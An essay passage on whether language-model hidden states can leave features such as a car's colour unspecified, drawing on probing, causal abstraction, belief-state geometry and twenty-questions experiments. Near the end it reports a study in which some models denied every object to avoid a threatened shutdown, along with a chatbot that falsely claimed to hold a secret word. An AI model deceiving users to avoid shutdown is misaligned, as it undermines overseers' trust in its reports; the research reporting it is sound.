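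Harding tests for misrepresentation by moving a hidden state toward the correct value. In a made-up example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its hidden state represents the noun "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the state so that probes classify the word as a noun, leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word, according to the test.

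Real experiments can only approximate these tests, because nobody can train a probe for every other property that an intervention might disturb. Harding therefore treats the evidence for a representation as a matter of degree.

The tests also have trouble when a text leaves out a detail. Harding gives each input a true probability distribution over a fixed set of labels, and each probe outputs a distribution over the same set. If the labels are all colours, the only way to record that a text doesn't mention colour is to spread the probability evenly among them, which is also how we would record that each colour is equally likely. The intervention that tests for use doesn't help, because it pushes the probe toward an even output. It can show that a network uses colour when the text supplies one, but not whether the state for "The car stopped" leaves out colour or represents even odds. A "not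 stated" label would help if experimenters also tested behaviour that should differ between the two cases.

### Inheriting content from an algorithm

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain use through the part a state plays in an algorithm. They discuss a task in which someone sees two shapes and two faces. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A simple algorithm stores whether the shapes match in one variable and whether the faces match in another, then compares the two.

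A network implements this algorithm if we can pair its internal states with the algorithm's variables so that interventions have corresponding effects. For example, if switching the face variable from "different" to "same" changes the algorithm's answer, the corresponding change to the network must change its answer too. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the network's state then inherits the content of the variable, in this case that the two faces have the same expression. This assumes that the network's inputs and outputs already have content.

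One of their examples is a small network with hand-picked weights. Let x and y be the expressions on the two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. The network computes max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), and the next layer uses only the sum of these two numbers.

| Faces | Hidden numbers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two smiles or two frowns | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| A smile, then a frown | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| A frown, then a smile | 0 and 1 | 1 |

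When the expressions differ, a probe could recover from the hidden numbers which face is smiling. But the rest of the network can't use this information, because the sum is 1 either way. If the state inherits its content from the algorithm's variable, it represents the faces as different without representing which one is smiling, so its set A includes both orders.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. In earlier work, Geiger and colleagues examined a network that had learned the task and found no set of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. They did find a match after rotating the axes of the space of hidden states, which let them look at directions in that space instead of single neurons.

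Allowing more complicated ways of pairing states with variables creates a serious problem. According to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if any pairing is allowed, a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task, under some minimal assumptions. One algorithm might give every car a default colour and discard it before answering, while another never gives the car a colour. Both produce the same answers, so a network that met the assumptions would implement both, and its hidden state would both represent the car as having a particular colour and leave the colour unspecified.

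Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements both algorithms in a minimal sense, but deny that both explain its behaviour equally well. They prefer an algorithm that also predicts what the system will do with new inputs. For example, a child who solves the task by checking whether each pair matches should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Restricting the pairings to directions also helps, though Geiger and colleagues think researchers may need to allow more complicated ones. So the causal account needs a standard of good explanation before it can show that a state's content is partly indeterminate.

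We also need such a standard to identify misrepresentation. Suppose a network follows the face algorithm except on one pair of faces, which it wrongly treats as matching. We could call this an error, or say that the network perfectly implements a more complex algorithm with an exception for that pair. To call it an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits the network's behaviour less exactly.

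### When relations between states carry content

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory applies the requirement of use to relations between hidden states. The hidden states for a car and a fire engine are always some exact distance apart, but on Mallory's view, this distance represents a relation between the car and the fire engine only if some operation in the network uses it.

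The attention heads in language models, the units that move information between words, compare pairs of hidden states by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Mallory contrasts these models with older recurrent networks, which compress a text into a single hidden state and have no operation for comparing the states of different words.

Mallory therefore distinguishes how many dimensions a medium can vary along from how many the system's operations are sensitive to when they use the medium to represent. We could add a thousand coordinates to a hidden state without adding any operation that uses them. This is a problem for Lässig's proposal that a state's relations to other states determine its content, because researchers can calculate many relations that the network never calculates.

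### Four questions about one hidden state

These accounts suggest a procedure for finding out what a hidden state represents on one dimension. For the car of no stated colour, we can ask:

1. Can a probe decode colour from hidden states when the text specifies it?
2. Does changing a state along the colour direction alter the network's behaviour on questions about colour, and little else?
3. Does the network treat the car of no stated colour like a car of any stated colour?
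4. Does the state change when the text later supplies the colour, and does the network treat this as new information or as a correction?

Decoding and intervention show whether the network can represent colour at all. If it can't, it is unsurprising that it represents no colour for this car. If it can, it still may not represent a colour for every car, so we need to compare the case where the car's colour is unspecified with cases where it is specified.

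For the comparison, experimenters could continue the story with a witness who says she saw a green car stop, and measure the probability the model gives to text that calls her mistaken. This probability should be high after "The red car stopped" and after "The red or blue car stopped", but low if the model represents nothing about the car's colour. They could then add "The car was blue" and see what changes.

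| Content of the unspecified state | Compared with specified cases | When the text adds "The car was blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Unlike any stated colour, since every colour fits equally well with the state | The state comes to represent blue, with nothing to correct |
| Broad property, such as a bright colour | Like every bright colour in ruling out grey, but unlike any one of them in other ways | The state becomes more specific, whereas "The car was grey" would conflict with it |
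| Spread, such as 70 percent red and 30 percent blue | Like a text that gives those odds | The state changes more than it would after "The car was red" |
| Default of red | Much like a car that the text calls red | Blue replaces red, with less sign of contradiction than if the text had said "red" |

Experimenters can't distinguish a spread from a default by a single answer, because both can make red the most likely answer. They may have to test several consequences, and even then a strong default and a 95 percent chance of red might remain indistinguishable in practice.

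A hidden state that is silent about colour is also hard to distinguish from one that represents a spread over all colours, because a language model must assign a probability to every possible next word. When someone asks for the car's colour, the model will output probabilities for "red", "blue" and "white" whatever the state represents. Those probabilities could come from the state itself, or later layers could supply them from general facts about cars once the question mentions colour. To find out which, experimenters could replace the part of the state that concerns colour with the same part from a sentence that states different odds. They would also need to try the part from another sentence that doesn't mention colour. If the state for "The car stopped" is silent, this second replacement should make no difference.

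### Commitments that an intervention creates

Suppose experimenters move h₁ from 0 to 1 and the model starts to describe the car as red. This is good evidence that a value of 1 represents red. But it doesn't show that the state represented any colour at 0, or a reddish colour at 0.3. The experimenters may have added the colour themselves, as an artist might colour in a stick figure's coat.

Small changes within the range that colourless sentences produce are more informative about the original state. If moving the casino car from 0.3 to 0 makes no difference to what the model does, its position at 0.3 wasn't a commitment. If the move removes a lean toward red, the lean was there before the intervention. The experimenters should check this through the story's consequences before asking about colour directly, because a direct question can create a commitment too. When people were asked to describe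 an imagined person's clothes, they usually gave an answer, even though most had probably not imagined any clothing before they were asked.

An intervention can also produce a state that no input would. In the network that compares faces, the two hidden numbers are equal when the expressions match and unequal when they differ. If an experimenter sets both numbers to 1, they are equal, but their sum is 2, and later layers respond as if the expressions differed. No pair of faces produces this state, so the response is weak evidence about what the network's ordinary states represent. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem in their strictest kind of abstraction by limiting interventions to values that actual inputs produce.

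Another risk is that the search for the right direction overfits. Geiger and colleagues warn that powerful search methods can find a variable that the network has only on the inputs used in the search. A colour direction found in sentences about parked cars should therefore also work in sentences about bicycles and curtains before anyone uses it to decide whether a new sentence leaves colour open.

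### Whether content is only an interpreter's gloss

Frances Egan would say that these experiments reveal facts about vehicles, not about content. As Mace and Roskies describe her view, a theory of neural computation maps physical states to vehicles and then maps the vehicles to mathematical functions. The claim that a vehicle represents a colour or an edge is not part of the theory itself. Researchers use it to connect the computation to what they want to explain and to pick out the causes that matter to them.

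For our network, Egan's theory proper would include the fact that later layers ignore h₁ between −0.5 and 0.5. "The network is silent about the car's colour" would be a gloss on that fact. A defender of the use view can reply that some glosses are clearly better than others. If we say that the network represents the casino car as slightly reddish, we will wrongly predict that moving h₁ from 0.3 to 0 changes what the network does. Egan can accept this, since she thinks glosses are indispensable. She and the defender disagree about whether the better gloss describes a further fact.

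Her challenge has more force when we ask what the content is about. The hidden state for "The car stopped" might represent the text as containing no colour word, which is fully determinate and correct. Or it might represent a car and leave its colour open. On the use view, the second description is better if the network uses the state to answer questions about the car, including questions that don't depend on the wording. But a text-only model gets any fact about the car through words, so an interpreter can often describe the same behaviour as being about the text or about the car. Yetman deliberately doesn't settle whether language models represent only text or the wider world. Until someone does, whether a given state leaves something open may depend partly on the interpreter.

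Mace and Roskies think researchers need such glosses to find the vehicles at all. They suspect that Egan's position will collapse into either pragmatism about both vehicles and content or realism about both. The search for a colour direction in a network depends on content in the same way, because it starts from sentences that researchers have labelled by colour.

### Whether the vehicle is as exact as it seems

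Mace's *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* raises a difficulty for the claim that the vehicle is determinate. To show that a vehicle is real, neuroscientists try to find the same pattern on another day, in another brain or with another tool. But it is unclear which properties have to match. When a neuron responds to a tilted bar, the vehicle could be the individual spikes, the whole sequence of spikes or the firing rate compared with normal. Researchers usually average or smooth the activity until two recordings count as the same, and Mace worries that this could merge different vehicles or remove details that matter.

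For artificial networks, Mace discusses criteria that Shea proposed in 2007. A type of vehicle should capture how the network performs its task and help explain its success on new examples. It should also abstract away from particular weights and patterns of activity, so that different networks trained on the same task can share it, just as "cat" and "CAT" are the same word in different shapes. By these criteria, the vehicle for "red" might be a whole region of the space of hidden states, such as every state with h₁ above 0.5. The exact value 0.93 would then not be part of the vehicle.

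This threatens the claim that a determinate vehicle can have indeterminate content, because that claim relied on the numbers being exact. The best reply distinguishes a type of vehicle from its instances. The word "cat" has no particular height, but every printed instance of it does. Similarly, each hidden state has an exact value on every coordinate even if its type covers a range of values, so the claim remains true of the instances.

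Even if this reply is correct, Mace is partly right. If later layers treat all values above 0.5 alike, the exactness of 0.93 is no more puzzling than the exactness of the ink in a stick figure. But if those layers use the difference between 0.93 and 0.97 to distinguish two shades of red, the more exact value belongs to the type as well. So we can't determine how exact the vehicle is until we know how the network uses it.

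The number of vehicles in a state may also depend on the method. Researchers often train sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into simpler parts, and the number of parts they find depends on the autoencoder's settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that this is a problem only if every network has a single correct breakdown, and that different breakdowns may suit different purposes. This fits the use view if we specify the behaviour we want to explain. A breakdown with a part for "coloured" but none for "red" or "blue" can't show whether the network distinguishes the two colours, so researchers who use it may mistake a limit of their method for indeterminate content.

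### Representing distress and being distressed

Evidence that a network uses a representation of a property doesn't show that the network has that property. A drawing of a weeping child isn't sad, however clearly it shows the child's sadness. Similarly, a state may represent distress and influence what a language model does, but it doesn't follow that the state or the model is distressed.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied why language models sometimes appear to react emotionally. They found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In a 2026 summary with the same title, Anthropic suggests that training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits, so it may be natural for them to develop internal machinery that emulates parts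 of human psychology.

Anthropic reports that the directions for particular emotions become active when a text depicts characters showing those emotions. The directions also track the model's reaction as a situation the user describes becomes more dangerous. When a user writes that everything is terrible, a "loving" direction becomes active before and during the model's sympathetic reply. Representations of positive emotions correlate with the model's preferences, and pushing hidden states along these directions changes those preferences.

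These findings about information and use support the claim that the model represents emotions and that these representations affect its behaviour. But this doesn't mean that it feels them. A novelist's idea of fear affects what they write even when they are calm. An active fear direction also doesn't by itself settle whose fear the model represents. It could be a character's, the user's or that of the assistant the model is playing, or the content could not specify whose it is.

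Stanford's Luo Lab thinks the experiments show that a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention could be useful for language models. The lab considers it debatable whether we can learn about emotional computations in biological brains from those in a model. Monitoring can be useful either way, because a direction that predicts harmful behaviour is worth watching whether or not the model feels anything.

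Functionalists could still argue that a model is distressed. They hold that a state is a mental state because of the role it plays in a system, so a state that did everything distress does would be distress. But this argument depends on the state's role, not on its content, and distress in people does more than influence preferences and replies. Representing distress is also different from being distressed, since a doctor can represent a patient's distress without feeling any, and an animal can be distressed without representing distress.

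## Whether trained networks leave features open

On the use view, a hidden state can leave a car's colour open even though it has an exact position along the colour direction. Trained networks might never do this, and might instead fill in every detail that the text omits, as Boggess's program did when it put the fly below the shelf. The evidence comes from general words, from networks that track several possibilities at once, and from language models told to choose something secretly.

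### An average of three triangles

A simple way to build a representation of triangles in general is to average representations of particular ones. Suppose a network represents a triangle by listing its three angles, largest first, and has encountered triangles with angles of 60-60-60, 90-45-45 and 120-40-20 degrees. Their average is about 90-48-42. These angles add up to 180 degrees, so the average represents a particular right triangle.

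Locke wanted an idea of a triangle that was neither right-angled nor oblique. This average is right-angled, but the right angle may belong only to the vehicle, not the content. The same average can have different contents depending on how later layers use it. If they use the list to answer questions about triangles in general and ignore the 90, its content leaves the angles open. If they use it to predict that the next triangle will have a right angle, its content is specific and will often be wrong.

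The right angle also depends on the order of the numbers. If the network had listed the last triangle as 20-40-120, the same triangles would have averaged about 57-48-75, which has no right angle.

In another format, the average might not match any triangle. Suppose the network has one coordinate each for acute, right-angled and obtuse triangles, and sets the correct one to 1 and the others to 0. Averaging one triangle of each kind gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which no single triangle would produce. This avoids the accidental right angle, but a network that gave equal probability to the three kinds could produce the same list. So we can't tell from an average alone whether it stands for a typical case, a general kind or a spread of probability.

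### Words that cover two things

In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue tested whether language models keep general words general. They altered a collection of recipes and a collection of children's stories by replacing pairs of ordinary words, each with a single invented word. Some of the invented words were ambiguous, such as "structalade" for "structure" and "marmalade". Others were general, such as "papango" for mango and papaya, or "yellurple" for yellow and purple.

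The researchers chose the pairs by how similar the ordinary words were in their typical contexts. For each collection, they took the 50 ambiguous words from the least similar pairs and the 50 general words from the most similar pairs, after removing any of the latter whose words didn't share a category. They then trained small models with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch on the altered text. For the models whose hidden states they examined, they replaced only half of the occurrences of the ordinary words with invented ones, so these models also learned "mango" and "papaya".

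To test "papango", the researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of several sentences:

- x₀: "This is another papango, like the other one."
- x₁: "This is another papango, like the other mango."
- y₁: "This is another mango, like the other one."

The states x₂ and y₂ come from the same sentences with "papaya" in place of "mango". The researchers then calculated

shift = ½ [(cos(x₁, y₁) − cos(x₀, y₁)) + (cos(x₂, y₂) − cos(x₀, y₂))]

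Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The shift is positive if mentioning a mango makes the papango sentence more like the mango sentence, and mentioning a papaya makes it more like the papaya sentence. If the first similarity rose from 0.60 to 0.75 and the second from 0.50 to 0.60, the shift would be 0.125.

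The states for ambiguous words shifted in the middle layers toward whichever meaning the sentence supplied, while those for general words hardly shifted. When the sentence supplied neither meaning, the states for ambiguous words leaned toward the more common one, which looks like a default.

Regneri and colleagues offer two explanations for the results on general words. The model may keep a word general when further detail makes no difference to what it generates next, or the paired words may be so similar to the invented word that a shift is hard to detect. The second explanation is a serious worry because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. If the papango sentence already has a similarity of 0.97 to the mango sentence, mentioning a mango can add at most 0.03. The choice of pairs makes such a high starting similarity likely. Mango and papaya have a similarity of 0.90 as words in the recipes,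 whereas flag and tummy, the parts of the ambiguous word "flammy", have a similarity of −0.24 in the stories. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being general from the effect of covering two similar words.

Some of the general words are also closer to lists of alternatives than to determinables such as "coloured". "Yellurple" covers yellow and purple but none of the colours between them. Opposites tend to occur in similar contexts, so these words also include "thinick", which covers thick and thin but not medium thickness, and "dryet", which covers dry and wet.

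Even if the words had been better chosen, the lack of a shift would be poor evidence that the model had left the kind of fruit open. "Like the other mango" suggests that this papango is a mango too, so a model that had left the kind open should now represent it more specifically. If its state doesn't change, the model may have failed to connect the two halves of the sentence.

The first explanation fits the use view better. In a recipe, little may depend on whether a papango is a mango or a papaya, so the model would have no use for the distinction. Researchers could test this with stories in which the difference matters later. In a story about a character with a mango allergy, for example, they could measure whether the model predicts an allergic reaction after "like the other mango" but not after "like the other papaya".

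### Codes that generalise

Neuroscientists often use "abstract" in a different sense. Bernardi and colleagues call a neural code for a property abstract if a classifier trained to decode the property in some conditions also decodes it in new ones. Passing this test doesn't show that the code leaves anything out.

Suppose one network sets its first coordinate to +1 for red cars and red bicycles and −1 for blue ones. A second network uses +1 for red cars and blue bicycles and −1 for blue cars and red bicycles. A probe trained to decode colour from cars will be perfect on cars in both networks. On bicycles, it will be right every time in the first network and wrong every time in the second. Only the first network has an abstract code for colour in this sense. Kutluozen and colleagues ran a similar test by training probes on underwater scenes and testing them on Wild West scenes.

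Every state in the first network still has a definite colour. The code leaves open the kind of vehicle, since a value of +1 fits both a red car and a red bicycle, but the rest of the state may specify the kind exactly. This is a little like Berkeley's thinker, who considers a figure merely as triangular while having a particular triangle in mind. Finding that a network has learned an abstract code for colour therefore doesn't show that it ever represents a car without representing its colour.

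### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Some of the clearest evidence about spreads of probability comes from networks trained on the output of simple machines. At each step, such a machine prints a symbol and moves to a new internal stage. An observer sees only the symbols. Mathematicians call this a hidden Markov process and its stages "hidden states", but "stages" avoids confusion with a network's hidden states.

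One machine prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point should give a probability of 1/3 to each of its three stages: about to print 0, about to print 1, and about to print a random bit. Suppose the first digit they see is 1. The machine was either about to print 1, which has weight 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, or about to print a random bit that happened to be 1, which has weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights become probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. In the first case the machine is now about to print a random bit, and in the second it is about to print 0.

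In general, let p(i) be the probability of stage i, and let T(i, j, x) be the chance that the machine prints x and moves to stage j if it is in stage i. After seeing x, the new probability of stage j is

p′(j) = Σᵢ p(i) T(i, j, x) / Σᵢ Σₖ p(i) T(i, k, x)

For this machine, some of the results are:

| Digits seen | About to print 0 | About to print 1 | About to print a random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
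|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a single point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one stage and the centre represents equal odds. For four stages the shape is a tetrahedron, and the general term is a simplex. A point in a simplex has an exact position, but it can represent a spread of possibilities, as the spike counts in a population code can.

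Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, asked whether networks place their hidden states in this way. They trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the output of two more complicated machines. The first had three stages and printed the letters A, B and C. An ideal observer's beliefs about it form a fractal pattern inside the triangle. When the researchers used linear regression to project the network's 64-number hidden states onto a plane, the states formed almost the same pattern.

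The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared for inputs left out of the regression. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that each hidden state was paired with the wrong one, the regression put every state near the centre of the triangle. These controls make it unlikely that the regression had produced the pattern from unrelated numbers.

Observers of the second machine can hold different beliefs about its stage but make the same prediction about the next symbol. In the table, an observer who has seen nothing and an observer who has seen 0, 1 both give the next digit an even chance of being 0. The first doesn't know what the machine is about to do, while the second knows that it is about to print a random digit. Observers need to distinguish these beliefs because they lead to different predictions later. An observer of the second machine can have 36 possible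 beliefs, many of which share a prediction. Differences in belief accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in prediction accounted for 31 percent.

The researchers could recover these beliefs only by combining the hidden states from all the layers. Someone who had examined a single layer might have wrongly concluded that the network left the stage open. The failure of a linear method can mislead in the same way. According to Shai and colleagues, a hand-built transformer predicts this machine perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

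### Language models and spreads of probability

The 2024 experiment used networks trained only on the machines' output and didn't test whether the networks used the beliefs. Balcells, Lee and colleagues addressed both limits in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). They gave six existing language models long sequences of letters from 40 machines, including 30 they designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, linear regression recovered an ideal observer's beliefs from the best layer with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the machine and the model.

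These scores somewhat overstate how well the models track the machines, because hidden states from much simpler letter sequences also scored surprisingly well for most kinds of machine. But for the more informative machines, the hidden states contained information about beliefs that neither the next-letter probabilities nor the most recent letter could explain.

The researchers also changed the hidden states for the last ten letters to match a different belief. In later layers, this made the models' predictions fit the new belief better than the one the actual letters supported. Inserting a random belief didn't produce the same shift. This is good evidence that the models use something in this part of the hidden state. But each belief implies a prediction about the next letter, so the models might be using only that prediction. Balcells and colleagues don't settle whether the rest of the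 belief affects later predictions.

The evidence from ordinary language is weaker. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on natural-looking text whose hidden source moved through eight stages in a ring. The model's hidden states contained a noisy version of an ideal observer's beliefs. However, the R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control model that had seen the eight stages equally often. Most of the fit may therefore come from recognising the current stage by its typical text, and only a little from having learned the order of the stages.

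In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for simplex shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. Such a shape can arise even if the positions inside it add no information about what comes next. Of 13 promising candidates, 3 passed a predictive test near the corners and 4 passed in the interior. Levinson treats these results as preliminary evidence.

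So networks can represent a spread of probability. These experiments don't show whether networks can also leave a feature out altogether, because the machine's stage affects the next symbol, and a network that didn't represent it would make worse predictions. The colour of a car rarely affects the words that follow "The car stopped", so a language model can leave it out and predict almost as well.

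A simplex also has no point that leaves a feature unspecified, since even its centre gives every option equal odds, which is different from making no commitment. If a network leaves colour unspecified, we should expect its state to have no usable position in the colour simplex, rather than to be at the centre.

Limited capacity is also a practical reason to expect a network's content to be non-committal about some features. If a car has 20 yes-or-no properties, there are over a million possible combinations, and a full spread of probabilities needs a separate number for all but one of them. The hidden states of one model in the 2026 study have 4,096 coordinates. Twenty numbers would be enough if the properties were independent, but many properties of cars go together. Shai and colleagues expect networks trained on ordinary language to compress their beliefs, but they don't yet know what this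 would discard. If compression discards a property completely, the network's content is non-committal about it, but if it merges similar possibilities, the content becomes a broad property.

### Directions for kinds of uncertainty

A text can also state that something is unknown. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that correspond to four reasons for uncertainty: ambiguity, incomplete information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. They collected words that express each kind of uncertainty and words that express the corresponding certainty. They then used the average effect of changes in a middle layer on the final layer to work out which middle-layer direction favours each word. For each kind of uncertainty, they subtracted the average direction for the certainty words from the average for the uncertainty words, and adjusted the four resulting directions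 to be at right angles to each other.

Because these directions might reflect only the chosen words, the researchers separately compared hidden states from pairs of prompts that differed in one kind of uncertainty without naming it. The differences favoured words that fit each kind, such as "ambiguous" for ambiguity, "controversial" for conflicting evidence and "unable" for missing information.

The directions helped predict wrong answers when combined with the spread of the model's next-word probabilities. Across three models and four sets of questions, the combined score ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 71.1 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Using only the length of the model's reasoning gave 68.6 percent. When the researchers compared only answers with reasoning of similar length, the figure for length fell to about 52 percent and the figure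 for the combined score to about 69 percent. Pushing hidden states along the directions also made the models hesitate over simple questions.

An example with Qwen3.5 shows why these directions may not detect silence. Asked whether Hamlet was left-handed, the model answers that Shakespeare never specifies this, and at the word "specifies" its state leans toward missing information. The model is representing the play as leaving the question open, which is a definite claim about the play rather than silence about Hamlet's handedness. There would be no reason for this direction to activate in a model that had never represented the question.

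The method also describes each state as a mixture of the four kinds of uncertainty, which puts every word at some point in a tetrahedron. If a state leans equally away from all four directions, toward certainty, the formula in Braun and colleagues gives each kind a raw score of about 0.31. If it leans equally toward all four, each score is about 1.31. The mixture is 25 percent of each kind in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a confident state from a doubtful one. The researchers recognise this and use the raw scores to measure how much uncertainty there is.

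### Choosing a secret object

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests that a chatbot in the first player's role generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, without ever choosing an object. We can think of it as maintaining the set of objects that fit all the answers so far, and each new answer shrinks this set.

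Shanahan and colleagues proposed a simple test for a chatbot playing twenty questions. At the end of the game, the user asks the chatbot to reveal its object, then regenerates the answer. If the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits the earlier answers, it can't have fixed on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues took no position on whether the model internally represents the set of possible objects.

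*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns this into a classroom exercise and compares it with a version of the game described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the object emerges from the questions. Chatbots sometimes describe themselves in similar terms. In an example from *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 wrote that it was thinking of a secret five-letter word. When the user asked it to be honest, it wrote that it had stored no word and that its earlier claim was role-play. This is weak evidence because a model's description of itself can be as unreliable as its claim to have a word in mind.

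Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, measured the effect more systematically. They told one model to secretly choose one of ten numbers or ten objects, and another model asked the questions. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked the first model in the copy which item it had chosen, so that this extra question never appeared in the main game. They counted how often the reported choice changed from one turn to the next, and another language model checked whether the answers in the main game contradicted one another.

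| Model | Numbers: turns with a changed choice | Numbers: games with a contradiction | Objects: turns with a changed choice | Objects: games with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 29% | 27% | 7% |
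| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 0% | 33% | 2% |

Nearly every game included at least one change. The researchers turned off random sampling for the choosing models where they could, but some reasoning versions didn't allow this, so chance may explain part of their results.

GPT-4o never contradicted itself, although its reported choice changed in 43 percent of the turns with numbers. A model can avoid contradictions by checking each new answer against the conversation so far, without a secret object or even a stored list of the objects that remain. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep the same probabilities for its reported choice, changes fell from 37 to 14 percent of turns, but every game still contained a contradiction.

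Luo and colleagues describe the reported choices as the model's "internal beliefs". Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the extra question adds words to the conversation, which produces a new hidden state. The answer shows what the model favours after reading the question, which may differ from anything it represented before. The same problem arises when people describe an imagined person's clothes only after being asked.

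The transformer architecture supports this objection. The hidden states for earlier words depend only on the text up to that point, so they stay the same as the conversation continues. If a model had stored "panda" when it agreed to choose an object, that state would still be there twenty turns later. The changes Luo and colleagues found therefore can't be changes in a stored choice, and either the model never stored one or later processing stopped using it.

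Shkolnikov also explains that regenerating only the final answer is a good test because every attempt starts from the same hidden states, which are determined by the text so far and the model's fixed weights. Any difference between the answers therefore comes from random sampling. If the model names a panda in one attempt and a polar bear in the next, those earlier states hadn't fixed either animal.

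This doesn't tell us whether the earlier states represented nothing about which object it was or assigned probabilities to several objects. The model might already have given the panda 60 percent and the polar bear 40 percent, or it might have worked out these odds only after reading the question. Even if all the answers name a panda, we can't infer that the model had already chosen one. With sampling turned off, the answer to a particular question is fixed before the model works it out, just as the product of 17 and 63 is. If the question were worded differently, the model might name another object.

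Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, used a method that could help show whether trained networks leave features open. After some ordinary questions, they copied the conversation several times and asked about a different object in each copy. They counted a game as deceptive if the model denied every object. GPT-4o never did this, and Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen-3-235B never did it without a threat. When the instructions said that losing would mean being shut down, Gemini denied every object in 27 percent of games and Qwen in 42 percent.

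However, the instructions also required the model to write down its selected object at every turn. These games therefore test whether a model will deny a choice already in its text, not whether it can keep one without writing it down. The measure also ignores games in which a model says yes to two objects, which would suggest that it hadn't settled on one.

Researchers could repeat the method without the written choice and record the probability of "yes" in each copy. A model that had chosen one object should say yes only to that object and name it when asked an open question. If the model instead had a coherent spread over the objects, the probabilities should add up to about 1. If they added up to 3, or changed greatly with the wording, it would be hard to believe the model had either a chosen object or a coherent spread.

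Hidden states could then help distinguish a spread that existed before the question from one that the question produced. Researchers could train a probe on conversations that name the chosen object and apply it to the moment when a model agrees to choose secretly. The probe would output an object even if the model hadn't chosen one, so they would also need to swap the relevant part of the state with its counterpart from another conversation. If the swap changed which objects the model favoured later, the state already contained information about the choice. Luo and colleagues measured only answers and their probabilities, so their results don't settle this.

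A model can avoid the problem by recording its choice, as Shanahan and colleagues pointed out. It could write the object in a hidden monologue or encode it in the visible conversation. Later hidden states could then represent the object as they would any other fact in the text. Reasoning models can write such a note before they answer, but the note helps only if it is still in the text when the next question arrives.
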